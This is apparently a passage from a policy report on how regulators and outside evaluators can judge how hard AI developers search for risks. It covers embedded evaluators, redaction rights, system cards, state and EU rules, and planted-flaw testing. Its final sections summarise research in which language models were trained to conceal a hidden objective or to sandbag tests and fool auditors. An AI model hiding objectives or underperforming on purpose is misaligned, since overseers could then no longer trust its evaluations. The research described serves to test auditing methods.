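| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions. |

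The terms for outside evaluators have improved. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from outside the company under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its text (METR, 2026). By November, Apollo had the right to explain the effect of any redaction. This right matters because readers who don't know about a redaction may assume they are seeing all the evidence.

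Anthropic still has a lot of power to redact evidence, as its cuts to METR's October assessment showed. It is also unclear whether METR can see a model's architecture. Reuters reported that architecture, customer data and legally privileged information are off limits to METR, while UA.News lists the same three as grounds for redaction. METR could still take the architecture into account in its conclusions if it could see it but not publish it, but otherwise it has to rely on what Anthropic tells it.

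Companies reasonably worry that evaluators could take valuable secrets to rivals, and the information that matters for judging a risk is sometimes what a competitor would want. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing. Even so, according to its *Updates*, METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models. It believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

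Most facts about effort are not trade secrets of this kind. It would give a rival little help in building a model to know how many tests a team planned, ran and dropped, or how many days passed between the last test and the decision to release. An agreement could include a short list of such facts that the company may not redact. This would be more useful to an overseer than a general promise of transparency, because the company could not decide case by case that an embarrassing number was confidential.

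### Apollo's rule on conversations with employees

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish something just because an employee said it. If an employee says that a red team stopped after two of its planned six weeks, for example, Apollo can look for independent proof, such as the team's test logs, or ask OpenAI to attest that this is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

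The rule has some merit. Employees can be mistaken or know only some of the facts, as the people at Anthropic who first answered METR's question about training did. A formal statement also exposes the company to blame if it turns out to be false. And readers can learn from a refusal they can see, much as buyers can infer that a result is bad when they know a seller has it but won't disclose it.

But readers would know much less than Apollo. OpenAI could refuse because the statement was true and embarrassing, or because it would reveal something about the model's design, and both refusals might look the same in the report. The rule is also hardest to apply to missing work, because a test that nobody ran leaves no log. Apollo might find an old plan that mentions the test but no results. If the team discussed the idea only in a meeting, an employee's memory may be the only evidence.

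OpenAI also keeps a list of employees it has approved to speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that the evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Neither option helps an employee who wants to raise a concern without OpenAI knowing.

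Suppose five employees know that the red team stopped early, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it in a private conversation. An evaluator who talks to all five has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If the employees think their managers will find out, and each one's chance of mentioning it falls to 5%, the evaluator's chance drops to 23%. An evaluator who heard nothing could still truthfully report that none of the five raised a concern.

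### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The accounts differ on almost every important point. OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, called this a "breach of trust", and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

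The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says OpenAI objected to the manner of communication with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Balesni has also said that in his last week at OpenAI, he watched outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. After the November announcement, the three argued that its terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to. They are in a good position to know how the company works, but they are not neutral judges of it because it had just dismissed them.

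Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or lost their jobs for being candid. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, their former colleagues will probably say less to evaluators if they are unsure which conversations could end a career. A list of approved employees may help, since the people on it know they have permission to talk, but it doesn't help a junior researcher who ran the test and isn't on the list.

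In September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff and for companies not to retaliate against evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions. It does not call for the same protection for employees who talk to evaluators, an omission that looked important after the events of October. METR's proposal, published the day before its agreement with Anthropic, also called for private interviews with staff.

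### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest, because reporting that Claude was dangerous would hurt its own sales. The open letter, which appeared on the same day as Accenture's agreement with Anthropic, includes among its minimum conditions that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. iTnews' *Accenture to train 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude* describes such business between Accenture and Anthropic, including joint products for banks, hospitals and governments. Accenture has a similar deal with OpenAI.

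Anthropic also pays for the work directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic defended this as a response to the urgency of the problem and said that pooled or government money should eventually replace it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, it would average about 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion, so Accenture could afford to lose it. Losing it might matter more to the people at Faculty who do the evaluations, because their team's budget could depend on it.

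METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and is paying for its own work at Anthropic. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could offend a developer without endangering its funding. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has nevertheless questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. AI companies also give METR access to their models, along with free tokens, the units they charge for when someone uses a model. METR could buy the tokens itself, but it would still depend on the companies for access.

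OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire's work under its agreement with OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It therefore resembles consulting more than oversight, and is unlikely to show the public how thoroughly OpenAI has looked for risks.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and even a developer that never interferes in the reviews can favour evaluators it expects to be lenient. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism. Pooled funding, which Anthropic supports, would not change this unless someone other than the developer also assigned the evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment.

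The developer can also narrow the access later. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report, says OpenAI has the right to withhold information from Apollo for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property. Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess. A longer list in a later report would be a rough sign that access is shrinking.

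### Can six people keep up?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A team with employee-level access also receives as many documents as an employee does, and he expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with them. In his experience of security audits, a small team finds real problems in the areas it reaches but never gets to the rest.

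Six readers who each read 100 transcripts a day, without a day off, would need about 42 years to get through the 9.2 million that Claude read after Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. Evaluators can have AI systems do much of the reading, as Anthropic did, but then they have to find out how often those systems miss something.

A team needs to read much less to judge how hard the developer looked for risks than to find every risk itself. It can pick a few important claims in the safety case and reconstruct how the developer arrived at each one, from the first plan to the last test. Like the sampling done by nuclear inspectors, this would be better at exposing general neglect than a single serious omission.

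Some of the new teams are quite large compared with those in earlier reviews. Apollo's six people will have about 24 person-months if they work full time. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had about four, and METR and Redwood Research had about one and a half at OpenAI in the summer. The length of time on site may matter as much as total person-months. A company can be more careful than usual for three weeks, and evaluators who leave after six weeks won't see whether it later runs a test it promised.

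### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with the supervision of large banks, where regulators keep examiners permanently on site. The comparison is apt in that a bank's published accounts can also fail to show how carefully it checks its risks. Krell thinks the comparison reflects poorly on Anthropic, since large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice.

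Research on banks gives some evidence that close supervision changes behaviour. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each US Federal Reserve district, which receive extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, but grew just as fast and were just as profitable. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied savings institutions in the American South after their supervisor moved its office to another city in 1983 and lost much of its staff. The rules stayed the same, but the institutions had fewer examinations and took more risks.

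These studies measure the effect of more supervision, and neither isolates the effect of having examiners on site. The examiners in both studies also work for a government. A bank can't choose its examiner, withhold its loan files or end the arrangement, and the regulator can order the bank to change. METR can do little more than publish. It does have the advantage that outsiders can read and criticise its conclusions, whereas bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential.

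Examiners who spend years inside a bank can also start to see things as the bank does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report criticised the supervisors for deferring too much to the banks and described staff who were reluctant to speak up. Rotating examiners is a common remedy, but each new examiner has to learn the bank from the beginning. AI evaluators face the same choice, and it is probably harder for them because METR's staff and Anthropic's safety researchers already belong to the same small professional community.

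Seeing a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make it correct them quickly. Evaluators embedded at AI companies don't have the legal powers those supervisors had.

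## What developers disclose about their effort, and what the rules require

Most people who have to judge an AI model work outside the company that built it, and they rely mainly on two kinds of published document. A safety framework sets out how a company intends to find and control serious risks, and a system card, also called a model report, describes the tests it ran on a particular model. Several research groups have counted what these documents contain, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require some of them.

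### What safety frameworks promise

The most detailed count is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention and 100% on one where it met the highest possible standard. One researcher gave the first scores in each area, and others checked them for consistency.

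The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would reach 51%. The totals are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, so the results on individual criteria are more informative. Some of them concern investigative effort:

| What a company could promise | Result |
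|---|---|
| To search for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet | No company scored above 10%. |
| To bring out a model's abilities as well as a real attacker could | OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies 0%. |
| To repeat its evaluations at set intervals | Anthropic scored 100% and Naver 90%. Seven companies scored 10% or less. |
| To leave outside evaluators' findings alone | All twelve scored 0%. |

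Because of the gap in the first row, a company can keep every promise in its framework without ever looking for dangers outside usual categories like biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The rankings depend a good deal on what the raters count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues counted only what companies promise in their frameworks, while other ratings also cover safety research and system cards. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third.

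Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the newer versions as fuller but says they "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

### What system cards leave out

A system card should contain more about effort than a framework, since it describes work that the company has already done. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, including system cards and reports by outside testers. Only seven mentioned evaluators' resources, such as time, computing power and access to the model, and none gave a full account. Only three mentioned how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. One expert interviewed for the paper said that time and other resources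 are hard to measure when an evaluation is chaotic, which could explain some of the omissions.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked more closely at three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked how each chemical and biological benchmark was reported against STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria. They chose these cards partly for being among the most detailed available, so the average card was probably worse. None of the three fully described how the company had elicited the model's abilities or stated concretely what result would have disproved its conclusion.

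The card for o3 shows how much such details can matter. It reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of a virology skills test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But a reader of the card could easily have concluded from the equal scores that o3 posed no more risk than o1.

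*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies still tend to disclose their risk evaluations without enough detail about the methods. The average company's score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, though the index had added new indicators and companies, which may explain part of the fall. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found a similar lack of detail in Anthropic's 2026 card, and comparable limits in cards from OpenAI and Google.

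Companies do sometimes disclose how long outside testers had with a model. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected these figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them:

| Model | Outside tester | Disclosed testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
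| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Apollo Research, which also had early access to Opus 4.6, declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Readers learned more about effort from this refusal than they would have from a hurried report. For many other models, nobody has published how long the outside testers had. Readers can also learn little from the published times about testing by the developer's own staff, who can start much earlier.

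No one seems to have counted how often system cards state the hours or money a company spent looking for dangers. Nobody could tell from the cards alone how many tests companies ran but left out.

### What a survey of documents can show

A survey can show that a company promised little or left out something readers need to judge a result, but not how much work the company did. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with careful internal practices and a short framework may score lower than one that does less but writes well. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a system card.

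A good score may predict little about how much elicitation a developer does on a particular test. Anthropic's framework scored 75% for its approach to elicitation, but while that version was in force, Anthropic reported doing no extra elicitation on one of three tests of Claude Opus 4's ability to commit sabotage. Anthropic may not have broken any promise, since a general commitment to good elicitation leaves the developer a lot of room for judgment on each test.

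Published ratings also give companies a reason to write for the raters. Adding a sentence about elicitation takes almost no effort, while doing the elicitation may take weeks. If the median score rises from 18% to 40% over the next few years, that may be because companies are investigating more or because they have learned what the raters want to read.

The same difficulty affects a study of how companies respond when others find a danger. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) covers 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations. In those reports, 179 findings met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company linked to the finding. The 154 would include any problems that companies fixed quietly, as well as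 those they ignored.

The study is still useful to an overseer. In these cases, outside evaluators had already searched for risks, and the company only had to say what it changed. If companies rarely do even that, an overseer should not expect them to volunteer how hard they searched themselves.

### What the rules ask for

A law can require a company to publish documents, to test its models adequately, to let reviewers in, or to tell the truth. Only the duty to test deals directly with effort, and the main American laws do not set a minimum:

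| Rule | Publish | Test adequately | Admit reviewers | Tell the truth | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed; full reports go to the regulator | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | No minimum | No | Yes | $1 million per violation |
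| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | No minimum | No | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale. Developers can show they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code, evaluation teams must have adequate time, staff, computing power and access to the model. According to a passage that miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. All the periods in the table of testing times are shorter, although the first predates the Code and the companies' own teams may have had longer. The Code also requires elicitation to be at least state of the art and to match what people trying to misuse the model could do.

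Signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched for evaluators and could not find any. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must describe the resources that internal and external evaluators received. Staufer and colleagues found that only two of 21 governance documents asked for such information, including the EU's rules, which were then still in draft.

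The Code comes closer than any of the American laws to regulating effort, but its term "adequate" has no fixed meaning, and a red team could spend most of its 20 days on other projects and still meet the Code's only numerical requirement. The public usually won't see the full reports, so oversight depends largely on how closely the AI Office reads them. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026. Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined in July 2025, so it is still bound by the Act but can show compliance in another way.

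California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these companies must publish a framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. The report on a new model must also say how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company may lawfully report that they weren't involved at all.

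*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the thinking behind SB 53, which is that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check what they say. The law therefore holds a company mainly to its own promises, which makes vague promises safer for the company. A company that promises 200 hours of red-teaming and does 150 could face a fine, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and does 15 hours probably would not. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions.

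A developer that reports an investigation it never ran would break the law against materially false statements, but the penalty is small compared with the gain. In the two-round example, a developer that skips the investigation gains 16.8% of the value of approval, plus the cost of the rounds. If releasing a leading model were worth $1 billion, that gain would be at least $168 million. A $1 million fine would not outweigh it, even if the state were certain to catch the false report. The state could perhaps count each false statement as a separate violation, and a lawsuit would also hurt the developer's reputation.

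SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who may do more than fines to expose a developer that did not look hard enough for risks. But the protection covers disclosures about catastrophic risk, so an employee who knows only that a test was rushed may not know whether it applies.

Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Like SB 53, the act relies mainly on disclosure.

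There is no federal equivalent, and the proposed FRONTIER Act has not become law. In late September, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The White House accord that six companies signed that month is voluntary, including its pledge to work with an independent evaluator.

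### California's plans for auditors

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. They regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register from January 2029. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe the limits of the audit. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier for auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risk.

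These audits may reveal less about effort than their name suggests. A compliance audit can only check whether a company did what the law requires, and SB 53 doesn't require any particular amount of searching for risks. An auditor could truthfully report that a company fully followed a framework that promised very little.

SB 813 also lets the company pay its auditor, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor could still hope for more work, which was a large part of the problem with Gujarat's pollution audits. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

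An executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward. The state must now publish its criteria for expert auditors by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also asked a group of experts for stronger measures, which Newsom released on 18 November.

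The experts recommend that the state require independent testing at every stage of a model's development and set the basic standards itself. They also want it to license auditors, consider assigning them to companies, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Assigned auditors would have much less reason to please the company, and former employees risk less by speaking about skipped tests.

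As of early December 2026, these are still recommendations. Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). For now, a developer in California must publish disclosures, report incidents and tell the truth, but it does not have to give an auditor access.

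### Four levels of assurance

If audits become compulsory, the law will have to say how deep they should go. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels, each of which adds to the access of the one below:

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning, and a small amount of internal information | Abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out; differences between documents and practice |
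| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of test logs, computing records, full safety cases, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
| 3. High | Several years | The inside of every model, any decision, and internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Records that show any tampering, and sites they can inspect at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

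At level 2, auditors can begin to see how hard the company looked for risks. They repeat a sample of its evaluations to confirm that it ran them as described, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to detect negligence and the selection of favourable results. At level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them, so they could report finding no dangerous ability in three weeks without knowing whether the company had looked any harder.

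The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year and were not yet feasible in January 2026. METR's access at Anthropic already has some features of level 3, such as broad contact with staff and funding from sources other than Anthropic, but Anthropic can still block the publication of some information.

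For a company whose model is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, even level 3 would be cheap. The shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than the price. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have relevant experience and also stand to benefit from more audits.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, an auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors can. The company would then lose something by hiding a thin investigation. Without this rule, an auditor may just list the refusal among the limits of its work, where few readers will notice it.

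The levels describe how much an auditor could see. An auditor with level 2 access can still read the logs carelessly, so the paper also proposes a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

### Do records encourage companies to look?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that requiring companies to document their work and open it to outside scrutiny encourages them to take more care. A team that knows somebody will read its test records has a reason to run the tests properly. But documentation requirements may also discourage companies from looking for risks, because the records can be used against them in court. If a company records a warning and releases the model anyway, a victim's lawyer can use the record to show that the company knew about the risk.

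Both effects are plausible, and the law can change which is stronger. Suppose a round of investigation costs 5 and has a 30% chance of producing an unclear warning that the developer decides not to act on. If having that warning on file adds 50 to the damages the developer can expect to pay, keeping records raises the expected cost of investigating by 15, from 5 to 20. A developer that faces no penalty for ignorance saves 20 by not investigating. But if courts treat the failure to investigate as carelessness, and this adds 25 to the expected damages, investigating becomes cheaper.

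California lawmakers reduced the legal protection that SB 813 offered companies as they revised the bill. The March 2025 draft would have protected companies from civil liability for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, certification would only have created a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025)). Under the final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

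Immunity would have given companies a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier and stop looking for risks once they had the certificate. The final version avoids this because a court can still ask how good the audit was. But the final version also gives a nervous company less reason to volunteer, because although the audit may help in court, the report will list the company's deficiencies and the auditor must keep it for ten years. Nothing in the law counts the lack of an audit against a company.

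Brundage and colleagues suggest that the law should protect good-faith safety research and auditing without letting companies escape responsibility for harm. One way would be to bar victims from using an internal warning as evidence if the company promptly investigated it, while keeping the company liable for ignoring a warning. This would reduce the legal risk of looking for problems and give companies a stronger reason to act on the ones they find.

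The evidence on either side is thin. Anthropic corrected its account of how it trained Claude Opus 4 after METR asked for details, which supports Casper and his co-authors. But auditors in Gujarat had to file reports that hardly anyone checked, and many made up the readings, so scrutiny may encourage care more than the documents do. On the other side, some companies suppress the findings of their own cybersecurity investigations because they fear lawsuits. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI developers tested more or less after SB 53 took effect, and their published documents would not be enough to tell.

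Courts would also need some idea of what a reasonable search looks like before they could hold the lack of one against a company. The EU's 20 days is a crude starting point. The standards that California must identify for its expert auditors could become a better one if they cover how much elicitation a test needs and which records a company should be able to produce.

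## Testing the investigators with planted flaws and repeat investigations

A rule like the EU's 20 days measures the effort put into a search, but an overseer mainly needs to know how likely the search was to find a danger. Software engineers can estimate this directly by hiding known flaws in a program, asking people who don't know where the flaws are to inspect it, and counting how many of the flaws those people find.

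### Planted bugs

Engineers call planting flaws "error seeding", and they were doing it by the 1970s. They borrowed the method from an American air-defence system, which used it to keep radar operators alert.

Suppose an overseer plants 20 flaws and the investigators find 12 of them. Their estimated detection rate is 60%, the same as for one round in the two-round example. With only 20 planted flaws, this estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If the investigators also find 6 genuine flaws, those are probably about 60% of the total, so there would be about 10 genuine flaws, including 4 that nobody has found. The number still undiscovered would be about 9 if the detection rate were 39%, and about 2 if it were 78%.

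Planted flaws are also informative when the investigators find no real flaws, as in most safety cases, because a team that barely looked would miss most of the planted ones too. In the two-round example, an overseer who knew the investigators' detection rate would not need to know how many rounds the developer ran. The overseer could accept a clean report if the investigators catch more than about 79% of dangers. With 20 planted flaws, the investigators would have to find all 20 for the overseer to be confident of that, because finding 19 gives an interval that starts at 76%.

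These calculations assume that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. If the investigators found 6 real flaws but catch only 20% of them, the estimated total is 30, with 24 undiscovered instead of 4.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this assumption on 17 programs written by different people to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Both the planted errors and the programs' genuine errors varied widely in how hard they were to find. This gives the assumption some support, but two sets of flaws can cover the same range of difficulty and still contain very different numbers of easy ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the same question about neural networks but offers no ready way to make planted faults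 match real ones in difficulty.

### Comparing two searches

Instead of planting flaws, an overseer can have two teams search separately and then compare what they found. Biologists count animals in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and seeing how many of the next catch are already marked. The method is called capture-recapture, and *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) applies it to software inspectors.

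Suppose team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and 6 flaws are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's flaws. If it finds about half of all flaws, its own 10 suggest a total of 20:

(A's flaws × B's flaws) ÷ flaws on both lists = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

The teams found 16 different flaws between them, so about 4 remain undiscovered. If only 2 flaws had been on both lists, the estimated total would have been 60, with 40 undiscovered. When two red teams report completely different dangers, the lack of overlap suggests that both missed a great deal, even though their combined findings may look thorough.

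The estimate is too low when both teams tend to miss the same kinds of flaws. Suppose the program contains another 20 flaws that neither team's methods could reveal. The two lists would be the same, so the formula would still give 4 undiscovered flaws, when the true number is 24.

An experiment from the 1980s shows that people who work separately can still make related mistakes. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that the results ruled out independent failures at the 99% confidence level. Even mistakes that seemed unrelated sometimes made versions fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also suspect that people who design tests tend to overlook the same things as the programmers.

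AI investigators have a lot in common too. Many read the same research and use the same software, and some have AI models read transcripts for them. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) proposes a correction for inspectors whose results are correlated. But an overseer can measure the correlation only on flaws that somebody found, so flaws that everybody misses remain a problem.

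The formula also gives no estimate if both teams find nothing, because it then divides zero by zero. It is therefore more useful for problems that red teams find regularly, such as jailbreaks, than for a catastrophic ability that nobody has seen.

### Hidden objectives in language models

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted a flaw in a language model. They trained it on fake documents about made-up biases in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. The model learned to pursue whatever those biases would reward, and further training taught it to conceal this. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three could study the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that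 determine its behaviour. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed.

The pattern suggests that access matters, but one team without access isn't enough to establish this, because that team may just have been less skilled or less lucky. Three successes out of three are also weak evidence of a high detection rate, since the 95% interval for that rate extends down to about 44%.

Researchers can have an AI investigator repeat an investigation from scratch as often as they like, which human teams can't do because they know the answer after the first time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts and often fixated on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many copies of the agent raised the success rate to 42%.

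This increase shows overseers that more searching can measurably improve the result on a planted flaw. It also hints that the copies share blind spots, because many copies did only about as well as four independent investigators. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 43% chance of at least one success. The pooling process may also have missed right answers that some copies found. A different agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing a large number of suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

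### Harder tests

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners made the search harder by adding decoys. For Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained two models to underperform on certain tests and prepared three harmless ones. Two of the harmless models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. An opposing team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

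| Model | Truth | After 160 hours | After 80 more hours, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first stage and two in the second. After the first stage, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. They changed their minds when training Cedar on a single correct answer brought back the ability it had been hiding. The same technique would probably have caught Oak too, but they ran out of time before trying it on the hacking tasks where Oak underperformed.

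A developer writing a safety case after the first stage could have reported 160 hours of skilled work and still recommended the wrong model. The result comes from one team and five models, so it doesn't give a reliable detection rate. The first team also trained its models to fool investigators, which may have made them harder to detect than a model that learned to underperform by accident.

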